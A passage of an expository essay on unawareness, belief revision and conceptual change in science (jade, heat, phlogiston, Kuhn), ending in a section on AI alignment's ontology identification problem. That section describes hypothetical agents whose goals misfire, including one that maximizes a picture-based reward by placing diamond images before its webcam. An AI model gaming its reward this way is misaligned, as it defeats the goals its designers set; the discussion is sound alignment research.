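The jeweller has never thought about whether the stone is moissanite, which is different from giving that claim a credence of zero. Someone who gives a claim zero is certain of its negation, and Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that such a person would happily bet everything she owned on that negation. The jeweller isn't certain that the stone is not moissanite, because she has never considered the question. According to Schipper, a person is unaware of a claim if and only if she is also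 unaware of its negation.

The difference between ruling out moissanite and being unaware of it matters as soon as someone mentions it. Bayes' rule updates a credence by multiplying it, so a credence of zero stays at zero, and a jeweller who had ruled moissanite out could never come to suspect it by that rule. A jeweller who was unaware of it has no credence to multiply, so she can't apply the rule at all.

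Economists wanted to represent unawareness within a single set of states, because people sign contracts that don't cover things they didn't foresee. A partition is unsuitable for this. If the sparkle model is in a cell where it doesn't know that the box holds a diamond, it doesn't know this anywhere in the cell, so it also knows that it doesn't know. But someone who has never thought of the possibility can't know that they don't know it.

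*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses a story about Sherlock Holmes to examine a proposed alternative. A dog barks if a human intruder comes, and a cat howls if another dog does. Watson draws the right conclusion from either sound, but when the night is silent, he fails to notice that this rules out both intruders, so he still considers all three states possible. He then doesn't know there was a human intruder, and doesn't know that he doesn't know, so he seems to be unaware of the possibility. But the same definitions imply that he is aware of being unaware of it, which makes no sense.

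Dekel and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. Let Ω be the set of all states, K(E) the states in which a person knows E, and U(E) the states in which she is unaware of E. They require that:

- If she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular.
- If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E.

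Suppose the jeweller is unaware of moissanite in some state. Then she is unaware of being unaware of it. So she doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of it. But by the second requirement, it is true in every state that she doesn't know she is unaware of it. If people know whatever is true in every state, as the usual models assume, she does know this after all, which is a contradiction. In symbols, with ¬ for "not",

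U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Unawareness is therefore impossible in such a model. Weakening the assumption about knowledge allows unawareness only in states where the agent knows nothing at all. Under the weaker assumption, she can fail to know things that are true in every state, but she still knows whatever follows from each thing she knows.

The proof doesn't imply that people must be aware of everything or can't suspect they have missed something. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of, as long as he can't name it. They trace the problem to using one set of states both for what could really happen and for what the person can conceive. Later models, including one by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, use several sets of states, some with richer vocabularies than others. Each state in a richer set corresponds to a less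 detailed state in a poorer one, and someone with the poorer vocabulary reasons only with the poorer set.

### Adding a possibility to the list

When a customer mentions moissanite, the jeweller has to make room for it. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that she should keep the ratios between her old credences. If P is her credence before she becomes aware of the new possibility and P⁺ her credence afterwards, then for any two of her old, mutually exclusive possibilities A and B with positive credence,

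P⁺(A)/P⁺(B) = P(A)/P(B).

They derive the rule from assumptions about choice. One is that a person's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which other options she knows about. Schipper reports that he and Ma tested this assumption in 2017 and couldn't reject it, although their experiment only made people aware of extra outcomes in some lotteries.

The jeweller began with equal credences in diamond and zirconia, so she has to keep them equal. She might give moissanite 0.2 and the others 0.4 each. If moissanite also passes the tester with probability 0.95, one pass now gives diamond a credence of

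(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.66.

Her credence that the stone is diamond can't rise above 2/3, however many more times it passes, because the tester doesn't distinguish diamond from moissanite. She could tell them apart with a microscope, because moissanite splits light into two rays, so the edges of its rear facets look doubled from most angles.

The rule doesn't determine the figure of 0.2, and a great deal depends on it:

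| Moissanite before the test | Diamond and zirconia before the test | Diamond after one pass | Limit for diamond after many passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 0.50 each | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.49 each | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 each | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 each | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One could choose the figure by maximum entropy, which *Testing the Maximum Entropy Approach to Awareness Growth in Bayesian Epistemology* (Fuchs, Tešić and Hahn) explores as a way to handle new possibilities. With no other information, the simplest form of this method would give each of the three stones a probability of 1/3. But if the customer had described green and colourless moissanite as two separate possibilities, each of the four would get 1/4. The jeweller's probabilities would then depend on how the possibilities were divided, which is the problem the woman with the lists started with.

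The jeweller's credence in diamond also depends on when she hears about moissanite. If she hears after the first pass, when her odds on diamond over zirconia are 47.5 to 1, and then gives moissanite 0.2, her credence in diamond is 0.78 instead of 0.66. Both answers follow the rule. To get 0.66 in the later case, she has to give moissanite 0.33, because it would have passed the test too. The rule doesn't require this, since it only covers the ratios between old possibilities.

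### When the old ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson object in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that a new possibility can itself be relevant to the old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she was working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair and aren't just close friends. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for him, which he hadn't thought of. This new possibility reasonably makes an affair less likely relative to a close friendship.

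The same can happen when a possibility on the list splits into finer ones. In another example, a person wonders what film a cinema will show tonight. It could be in French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. Then she realizes that its language could be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because she thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded. She also associates easy language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller, which reverse Bayesianism would forbid.

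Defenders of the rule might say that she should have expected a thriller all along, since she already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she couldn't have drawn that conclusion before thinking of language as something that could be easy or difficult. Another defence divides the change into two stages. The person first becomes aware of the new distinction, which leaves the old ratios unchanged, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson see no reason for the second stage, because nothing further happens that the person could learn from. This seems right for the film, where she had all the evidence before she thought of the new distinction.

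They also consider a weaker rule, Awareness Rigidity, which requires her new credences to match the old ones given that one of the old possibilities is true. With moissanite at 0.2, the jeweller satisfies this rule, since diamond has 0.4 of the 0.8 left for diamond and zirconia. In the film example, she violates it, because the easy and difficult versions together make up all the old possibilities, yet her credence in a thriller changes. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational person could violate the rule when the new possibility excludes all the old ones.

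*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) raises a different problem with two examples that have the same form. In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give a credence of 1/2 to each of them being the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It seems reasonable to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, so your credence that the singer is *a tenant* rises above 1/2.

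In the second example, you are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realize that some coins have Stonehenge on that side. Your credence in heads and tails should stay at 1/2 each, but some of your credence in a lion should shift to Stonehenge.

| | Before | After (illustrative figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
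| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The credences start out the same in both cases and the new possibility enters in the same way, so a rule based only on these facts can't give them different answers. Steele and Stefánsson had earlier proposed keeping the ratio between the credences in two possibilities if the new one is incompatible with both. Mahtani shows that this works for the singer but fails for the coin, where it requires heads and a lion to remain equally likely.

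The coin also seems to violate Awareness Rigidity. Given that the result is heads or a lion, heads now has a credence of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, up from 0.5. This doesn't quite settle the question Steele and Stefánsson left open, because Stonehenge excludes heads and a lion but is one way for the coin to land tails.

The jeweller could be in either position, and her list of credences doesn't show which. If she gave diamond 1/2 because she buys equal numbers of stones from a diamond dealer and a zirconia dealer, then diamond and zirconia should stay equal when she learns of a moissanite dealer. If she gave it 1/2 because an honest supplier told her that half the stones in a mixed parcel are diamonds, then diamond should stay at 1/2, and zirconia and moissanite should split the other half. With zirconia at 0.3 and moissanite at 0.2, one pass would then raise diamond to about 0.71.

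Mahtani looks for the missing information in people's unconscious attitudes. Suppose the singer shouts something that shows he is a second tenant. If it's your first visit, you are only mildly surprised, but if you have known Bob and his landlord for years and neither has ever mentioned another tenant, you are astonished. The possibility had never occurred to you in either case, yet your surprise differs, so Mahtani argues that you must already have had some attitude towards it. This explanation fits the singer well but is harder to apply to moissanite, because a jeweller who has never heard of silicon carbide may have expectations about new imitations in general but none about this one in particular.

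In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) replies to Mahtani by separating two steps, revising what a person can conceive and extending her beliefs to cover it. He argues that Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first step before we can state a rule for the second. In the coin case, we would first have to settle that Stonehenge is a new way to land tails, and only then ask which credences to keep. That order is reasonable, but someone still has to explain why credence in "tenant" may rise in the flat case when credence in "tails" may not rise in the coin case.

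### Doubt about one's own list

The jeweller could also have doubted her original credences. Schipper shows that even a little doubt can make someone appear to break the rule. Suppose she is 90% confident that diamond and zirconia are equally likely and 10% confident that diamond is twice as likely, and she always acts on the opinion she trusts most. She then becomes aware of another distinction, such as between scratched and unscratched stones, and has to extend each opinion to cover it. If she can extend the first in ten equally plausible ways and the second in only one, each version of the first gets 9% and the second keeps its 10%. She therefore switches to treating diamond as twice as likely.

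This depends on her acting on a single opinion. If she averaged them, her credence in diamond would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, both before and after. The example is therefore stronger evidence against picking one favourite opinion than against keeping the old ratios. Schipper himself expects the rule to become more useful in economics, but thinks it less plausible when a new idea changes how someone sees the whole subject.

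The person who mentions a new possibility may also have a reason for doing so. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) applies reverse Bayesianism to a principal who offers contracts to someone whose costs she doesn't know. If he tells her about kinds of costs she hadn't thought of, she can sometimes infer from his incentives that certain kinds don't apply to him. The paper therefore requires her to keep the old probability ratios only among the kinds she can't rule out. It also requires "wariness", which means giving at least some of the new kinds a positive probability.

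A careful jeweller might reserve some credence in advance for "something else". Schipper illustrates this with an urn, where someone assigns probability 1/2 to drawing a red ball, 1/4 to a blue one and 1/4 to a new colour. When a green ball appears, she can split the 1/4 for new colours into 1/16 for green and 3/16 for colours still unknown, without changing the probabilities of red and blue.

But "something else" is hard to use as a hypothesis. Suppose the jeweller gives it 0.05 and divides the rest equally. To update on a pass, she needs the probability that an unknown kind of stone passes. If such a stone never passes, a pass raises her credence in diamond to 0.98. If it always passes, her credence rises only to 0.88. Steele and Stefánsson doubt more generally that a person can make sense of "none of the above" when she can't name the remaining possibilities.

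The philosopher Chloé de Canson defends standard Bayesianism against this worry. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* argues that becoming aware of something always means dividing possibilities more finely, and so becoming better able to tell them apart. On this view, moissanite was already among the jeweller's possibilities, but she couldn't pick it out. *On Algebra Relativisation* (de Canson 2024), a separate reply to Steele and Stefánsson, argues that tying the set of claims with credences to what a person is aware of leads to insurmountable difficulties. It would tie the set instead to the person's "subjective modality", roughly what is possible from their point of view. This avoids adding possibilities from nowhere, but the jeweller still needs some credence in moissanite when she first picks it out, and the size of that credence affects what she should conclude from the tester.

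*Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a way to act on such doubts without specifying the missing possibility. In the basic version, an agent is always certain that one of her current models is true, even if surprises have forced her to abandon earlier ones. In the extended version, she also estimates how likely each action is to surprise her, follows a rule for revising those estimates, and makes a best guess at the value of the resulting change in outlook.

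Suppose the jeweller thinks a thermal test has almost no chance of surprising her, but a microscope has a 5% chance. If she values discovering a flaw in her list at $5,000, the chance of a surprise is worth $250 to her, so she should be willing to buy a $100 microscope even though she is nearly certain the stone is a diamond. The economists Grant and Quiggin suggested basing the probability of an unlisted possibility on how often a person has been surprised before, which would give a jeweller once fooled by zirconia some grounds for the 5%. This approach works only for surprises she can recognize. If she sees the doubled facet edges but takes them for a flaw in the cutting, moissanite stays off her list.

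## What happens to a claim when the ontology is replaced

When the jeweller learned about moissanite, she added a kind of stone to her list and kept the kinds she already had. Larger discoveries change the existing categories, and it is then less clear what becomes of the claims people made with them. An old claim may have one obvious counterpart in the new ontology, two counterparts that can disagree, or none. It may also stay true while turning out to be about something less uniform than people thought. Each of these has happened in the history of science:

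| Old claim | In the new ontology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| There is a diamond in that box | True of the same boxes as before | Kept |
| This bowl is jade | True if the bowl is either of two minerals | Reinterpreted |
| The cup has more heat than the bath | True of temperature, false of the amount of heat | Split in two |
| Burning charcoal gives off phlogiston | There is no phlogiston | Abandoned |

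### Diamond and jade

In the 1770s the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier burned diamonds and collected the same gas that burning charcoal gives off, now called carbon dioxide. In 1797 the English chemist Smithson Tennant measured how much of this gas diamonds produce. He heated them in a gold tube with saltpetre, which supplies oxygen, and got as much gas as an equal weight of charcoal would give, or about 0.73 grams for a one-carat stone. He concluded that diamond consists entirely of carbon.

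After chemists found that diamond is carbon, jewellers still identified the same stones by the same tests, so "there is a diamond in that box" stayed true of the same boxes. But the claim now implied more, such as that the box held the same element as charcoal. The old usage didn't settle every later case, and people disputed whether factory-made stones counted as diamonds.

In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the name "jade" covered two minerals, nephrite (a silicate of calcium and magnesium) and jadeite (a silicate of sodium and aluminium). "This bowl is jade" is still true of a bowl made of either mineral, because the old category consists of the two new ones. But a dealer who inferred from "both bowls are jade" that they were made of the same mineral was sometimes wrong.

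The chemistry of nephrite and jadeite didn't require people to keep calling both stones "jade". Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years before large amounts of jadeite reached them from Burma in the eighteenth century. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues that they knew jadeite was new to them and extended the word to it anyway. They could have called it an imitation instead, and "this bowl is jade" would then be false of jadeite bowls.

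### Heat and temperature

Suppose a cup holds 250 grams of water at 90 °C and a bath holds 150 kilograms at 40 °C, in a room at 20 °C. The cup is hotter, but in cooling to room temperature it gives off 17,500 calories, while the bath gives off 3 million. So "the cup has more heat than the bath" is true if "heat" means temperature and false if it means the amount of heat.

According to the psychologist Susan Carey's *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (1988), the first group to study heat systematically did not distinguish heat from temperature. The group was a seventeenth-century academy in Florence whose members called themselves the Experimenters. Carey and her colleague Marianne Wiser found that the Experimenters' "heat" had both the intensity we associate with temperature and the causal strength we associate with an amount of heat. The Experimenters measured one variable,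 "degree of heat", which modern readers can see referred sometimes to temperature and sometimes to amount of heat.

Having only one word would not prove that the Experimenters had only one concept. They might have had no concept of amount, or they might have had separate concepts of heat and temperature and believed that the two always rose together. Carey argues that only looking at what a concept does in the theory can rule out these alternatives. The Experimenters never measured heat and temperature separately or studied how they were related, as the Scottish chemist Joseph Black did a century later. This is good evidence that they had a single concept, although it depends on interpreting their texts.

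The word "jade" still names two minerals, but no modern concept covers both heat and temperature. Combining equal cups of water at 80 °F and 100 °F adds their amounts of heat but averages their temperatures, giving a mixture at 90 °F. A historian therefore has to decide whether each of the Experimenters' claims was about heat or temperature.

Other concepts in use today may need the same treatment. In a letter thanking Carey for a paper on heat and temperature, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) wrote that "all concepts except mathematical ones are confused to some extent".

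### Phlogiston

For much of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things released. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated mercury oxide, which he called calx of mercury, and collected the gas that came off. According to the lecture slides *Chemical Revolution*, candles flared in this gas and mice stayed conscious longer than in ordinary air. Priestley called the gas, which Lavoisier later named oxygen, "dephlogisticated air" because it seemed to let burning things give off more phlogiston than common air did.

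The phlogiston and oxygen theories initially fitted the evidence about equally well. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* reports that the philosopher Philip Kitcher concedes this, but holds that the phlogiston theory could not deal with new evidence from the 1780s. His main argument, based on weight, is that burning appears to absorb oxygen rather than release a substance.

Rejecting phlogiston didn't require rejecting everything chemists had said about it. They had recognized that burning and rusting are similar processes. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that the theory got some of the world's causal structure right, and that some of its central terms can be regarded as referring to real things. The outcomes in the table therefore apply to individual claims, not whole theories. For example, "mice live longer in dephlogisticated air" may have survived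 even though "burning charcoal gives off phlogiston" was rejected.

### Repairing an ontology from a false prediction

Some of these changes can be written as formal operations. *Towards a Theory of Diagnosis of Faulty Ontologies* (Bundy, 2011) treats an ontology as a pair ⟨Σ, A⟩ of vocabulary Σ and axioms A, and a repair changes one or both. Bundy's program GALILEO, which works on theories in physics, can split a concept, merge several concepts, or make a quantity depend on a hidden variable. For example, the unexpected speeds of stars in spiral galaxies might lead it to split "matter" into visible matter, dark matter and the total. Another program, ORS, can add an argument to a relation. If a supplier unexpectedly asks about payment by credit card, ORS may change "pay(who, how much)" to "pay(who, how much, by what method)". Newton's physics changed weight in a similar way, from a property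 of one object to a relation between objects.

Bundy finds what needs repair by starting with a false conclusion that the ontology proves. If the logic is sound, at least one of the statements it directly follows from is also false. An "oracle", which may be another program or an experiment, identifies that statement. Repeating this leads back to a false axiom. Deleting the axiom might lose true conclusions too, so he prefers to add a condition that blocks only the false ones.

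A phlogiston theorist could have reasoned as follows:

1. A metal gives off phlogiston when it burns.
2. Phlogiston has weight.
3. The metal absorbs nothing.
4. So the burnt metal weighs less than the original.

A balance shows that 4 is false, since the burnt metal weighs more, but not which premise to reject, because nobody can weigh phlogiston by itself. Some chemists gave it negative weight, and others supposed that the metal absorbed something else as it lost phlogiston. Bundy says that experiments can serve as an oracle only for measurements and observations, so his procedure would stop where these chemists disagreed.

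### Kuhn's case for incommensurability

Kuhn doubted that modern chemists could even state the claims they had abandoned. He called such pairs of theories "incommensurable", which means having no common measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the idea goes back to Euclid, who applied it to lengths such as the side and the diagonal of a square. Kuhn came to it in the 1940s, while reading passages in Aristotle's physics that seemed like nonsense. They made sense once he realized that "motion" in Aristotle also covered growth and other kinds of change.

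One of Kuhn's examples is "planet". For Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, the Sun was a planet and the Earth wasn't. For Copernicus it was the other way round. This difference alone isn't a serious obstacle to translation, because a Copernican can define Ptolemy's planets as the bodies that appear to wander among the fixed stars.

Phlogiston is a stronger case, because people learned the theory's central terms together and defined them by one another. Phlogiston was a "principle", a category that modern chemistry doesn't have, and the theory's "elements" included many things that modern chemists don't call elements. Carey explains that this leaves a translator with two options. One is to keep the old words and explain them in a preface, but that teaches readers a new language instead of translating into theirs. The other is to replace "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" in some places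 and "oxygen-enriched air" in others. Kuhn complained that this produces a "disjointed text", because Priestley used the same word each time in the belief that all dephlogisticated substances shared a property that explained how they behaved.

This also complicates Quine's treatment of denial. A modern chemist can say "no x is phlogiston", just as anyone can say that nothing is Pegasus, but only with some understanding of what "is phlogiston" would mean. Kuhn would say that the chemist gets this understanding by learning the old theory. He accepted that people can learn such theories, which is how historians can explain them.

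Carey believes that young children's concepts can be incommensurable with adults'. A colleague asked her own four-year-old son whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said yes, and added that dogs have baby dogs and cows have baby cows. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and answered, "No ... worms have short worms." To him, babies were small, helpless versions of larger creatures, and a short worm was no more helpless than a long one because worms can do so little. He and his mother agreed that dogs have baby dogs, but they didn't have quite the same concept of a baby. Carey admits she knows of no word in children's language as foreign to adults as "phlogiston" is to modern chemists, so she argues from how children's concepts fit together.

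### Kitcher's reply and the role of reference

Kitcher accepts that the old and new terms don't match one to one. He argues that a term can refer to different things on different occasions, because speakers have more than one way of fixing what it refers to. Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" referred to nothing when he used it to mean air from which the phlogiston had been removed, but it referred to oxygen when he used it for the gas he had just made from calx of mercury. So when he reported that a mouse lived longer in dephlogisticated air, he said something true about oxygen.

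The kinds of occasion can be hard to tell apart. Priestley believed that the gas in his jar was air without phlogiston, so he had no reason to choose between the two ways of fixing the reference. The sample seems to matter more when he reports on a particular jar, but when he makes a general statement about the nature of air, his text may not be enough to decide.

Kitcher's approach is enough to work out which of Priestley's claims were true, but it doesn't preserve his reasoning. Priestley could infer from the absence of phlogiston in the gas that a candle should burn well there. If we translate "dephlogisticated air" as "oxygen", the premise about phlogiston no longer has anything to do with the conclusion, so Kuhn is right that the translated text is disjointed.

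*Incommensurability* (Sankey 2006) explains why translation matters less than one might expect for comparing theories. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that two terms with different meanings can still refer to the same thing, so claims that use them can conflict. Priestley and Lavoisier could both predict what a candle would do in a given jar, whatever they called the gas inside.

Some philosophers go further and hold that reference doesn't depend on descriptions at all. On this causal theory, someone introduces a name by pointing at a sample, and later speakers inherit it. That would explain why "diamond" still referred to the same thing after chemists discovered that diamonds are carbon. But Sankey notes that a sample can't identify a kind without some description. A diamond is also a gemstone, a piece of carbon and a solid, so pointing at one doesn't determine which of these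 kinds is meant. He favours combining the two accounts, and on the combined account the terms of different theories would still rarely refer to entirely different things.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend made a more extreme claim than Kuhn's later one. He held that a new theory replaces the old one's ontology and changes the meaning even of words for what people observe, so the two theories may have no comparable consequences. One of his examples was "temperature", before and after physicists explained it by the motion of particles. Norsen's *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* (2010) argues instead that temperature remained the same concept through two radical changes in the surrounding theory, even as physicists discovered new characteristics of it and new ways to define it. Norsen's view fits everyday practice better, since nobody had to reinterpret "the bath is at 40 °C" after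 learning that water consists of molecules.

### An agent built to make diamond

A chemist who learns a new theory can usually tell which stones to keep calling diamonds, but a machine whose goal refers to diamonds would need a procedure for doing this. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, uses a thought experiment to show why such a procedure is hard to find. The task is to design an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, so the difficulty can't come from a lack of computation.

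AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It receives observations and rewards and chooses actions to maximize its total reward. Its hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that could turn its actions into its observations and rewards. Shorter programs start with more weight. A program ten bits shorter than another starts with 2^10 = 1,024 times its weight. AIXI discards the programs that make wrong predictions.

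To change the goal from reward to diamond, a designer would need a rule for counting the diamonds in each hypothesis. But each hypothesis is a program, and only its outputs have a known meaning, such as the brightness of each pixel from a webcam. A successful program may model every atom in the room, but no general rule exists for finding the carbon in an arbitrary program. The designer could reward pictures of diamonds instead, since pictures are among the outputs, but the agent could then get the maximum score by placing such pictures in front of its webcam.

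Arbital next considers a version called AIXI-atomic, whose only hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms, as physicists might have imagined them around 1900. Every simulation marks each carbon atom with the number 6 and lists the atoms bonded to it. A short program can therefore count diamond by looking for 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. To set aside other difficulties, the entry assumes that the agent knows where it is in each simulation and how to calculate its webcam's data from the atoms there.

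The real universe obeys quantum mechanics, so none of these simulations describes it. But a computer made of classical atoms can simulate quantum physics, so AIXI-atomic can still fit its data. The simplest hypothesis that fits the results of quantum experiments is a universe containing a giant computer of this kind, which simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent then acts to maximize diamond in the universe outside that computer. It has no reason to value the diamonds that humans would recognize, and it is far from obvious what it would do to the real universe.

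AIXI-atomic can go on predicting its webcam data correctly, because a computer can reproduce nearly any data, so someone watching only its predictions would see no problem. The jeweller's list could at least fail visibly, when a stone passed exactly half its tests.

Arbital describes such an agent as caring only about fundamental carbon, meaning carbon that isn't made of anything else. To see why, write the expected value of an action a as

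Σ P(h) U(a, h),

where P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h and U(a, h) is the amount of diamond that results if h is true. AIXI-atomic gives every universe made of quarks a probability of zero. Now imagine an agent that gives such universes a probability of 0.999 but assigns every outcome in them the same value c. They add 0.999c to the expected value of every action, which makes no difference to which action is best. Both agents therefore choose as if only the atomic universes mattered.

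### Rebinding the goal

An agent with common sense would learn nuclear physics, conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with its electrons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls the task of designing such an agent the utility rebinding problem, where "utility" is the number the agent maximizes. It says that nobody has proposed even a candidate formula.

Rebinding also raises questions that did not arise under the old goal. Carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon, but eight neutrons instead of six. It forms the same bonds, so an agent that knew only about atoms and their bonds had no reason to distinguish them. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Such a crystal is heavier than an ordinary diamond of the same size, and half of its atoms turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

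"Six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" are both consistent with the old definition. The choice would affect ordinary diamonds too, because about 1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. If only carbon-12 counted, about 5% of the atoms in a natural diamond would not meet the definition, because they or one of their four neighbours would be the wrong isotope. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People may agree about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities but disagree about how much the chimpanzee matters morally, and further measurement need not settle the disagreement.

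One could write a program that searches each new model for something with the right structure. Arbital suggests looking for clusters of six of one thing, six of another and six of a third, bound to four similar clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. But using this description means deciding that carbon-13 and carbon-14 don't count, because it requires equal numbers of protons and neutrons.

The agent could also ask its programmers, but if its goal identifies them as objects made of classical atoms, it may lose track of them when it loses track of the diamonds. In a comment on the entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that this problem comes from a bad design that nobody would use. He argued that an agent has to learn what a programmer is in the first place, and can use the same method again under a new theory of physics. He thought that specifying a goal by hand in terms of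 a fixed ontology was a dead end, even for diamonds.

This seems right for ordinary cases. If an agent learned "diamond" from samples, it could re-examine them after learning about nuclei and find that they contain atoms with six protons. But the samples won't settle whether something made of carbon-14 can count as diamond, because they don't show which differences from them matter.

### Models with several levels

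An agent may need to rebind its goal long before it discovers any new physics. A realistic agent can't model every atom, so it would model an aeroplane as having wings when it thinks about flight and as made of atoms when it thinks about corrosion. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds well before it learned something new about their composition. The entry reports that no formal account of probability yet existed for models with several levels, and proposes starting with two.

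*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) also treats this as an open problem. Models at different levels don't match perfectly and may contradict one another. A contradiction is sometimes harmless, because the higher-level model is only an approximation, but sometimes it means that one of the models is wrong. Standard probability theory doesn't explain how to tell which is the case.

Demski and Garrabrant also see an advantage in having models at several levels. Everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which contain things like friends and houses, so a new theory of particles doesn't change those values. Tennant's experiment supports this, since people who wanted diamonds in 1796 wanted the same stones in 1798. But Demski and Garrabrant would also like to know what happens if the high level itself changes radically. Jade is a mild example of a change at the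 high level, because chemistry gave collectors a reason to distinguish bowls they had previously put in one category.

### De Blanc's corridor

There was a partial answer to the rebinding problem for very small models. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says that an agent faces an "ontological crisis" when it replaces its ontology and finds that its goal may not be well defined in the new one. One way to avoid such a crisis is to define the goal in terms of what the agent observes, as AIXI's designer did. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world, and observations are only a proxy for those effects.

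His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ must have the same possible actions and observations, but they can have different numbers of states.

The goal U gives a value to each state of the old model. To extend it to the new model, de Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities. He also needs a map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ even though it may not exactly reverse φ.

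He chooses the maps so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, read from right to left, should be close to T₁ˣ. Likewise, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The observations should match too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in the observation terms, which makes the table sizes incompatible, but the paper's prose describes the comparisons given here.) A computer adds up the differences, measured by relative entropy, and adjusts φ and φ⁻¹ to make the total small.

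In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. After ten runs from random starting points, the best map was:

| New place | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 |
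|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each new end place maps to the old place at the same end, and the new middle place maps about equally to the two old places nearest to it. The old goal gave a value of 1 to old place 4 and 0 to the others, so the new goal gives 1 to new place 5 and 0 to the others. The agent still tries to stand at the right end, as one would expect.

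Other goals and claims translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand at old place 3, it would now value new place 4 at 1 and the middle at 0.496. The claim "The agent is in the left half of the corridor", which used to mean old place 1 or 2, gets a value of 0.503 in the middle. This value isn't a credence about where the agent is, since it would still be 0.503 if the agent knew for certain that it was in the middle. The claim gets this value because the old model had no middle.

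De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is roughly true when starting from the old model, where every place returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. Starting from the new model, recovery is worse than he suggests, since the middle of the corridor returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. The old model also predicts some moves poorly. If the agent steps right from new place 2, it arrives in the middle, but predicting this move through the old model assigns a probability of only 0.283 to the middle and a higher probability to place 4.

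The right end survives so well partly because the agent can see it. The method could work less well for stones. Suppose the old model has separate states for diamond and zirconia, but the agent can only move the lid and look for a sparkle, so the two stones behave identically in the model. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. Swapping the old model's diamond and zirconia states changes no transitions or observations, so for any map that sends new diamonds to old diamonds, an equally good one sends new zirconias to old diamonds. An agent whose goal was to own diamonds might therefore end up collecting zirconias.

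De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and presents it as a way to open the subject. It covers only one class of models, and the computation becomes impractical when the models are large. His search found several solutions that small adjustments couldn't improve, so it is not guaranteed to find the best one. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths, or if the models are continuous. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

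## When claims can be translated between two models

De Blanc's maps don't distinguish between a diamond and a zirconia that behave identically. Quine thought any two people talking to each other face a deeper version of this problem, because nothing they say or observe determines what their words refer to.

### The linguist and the rabbit

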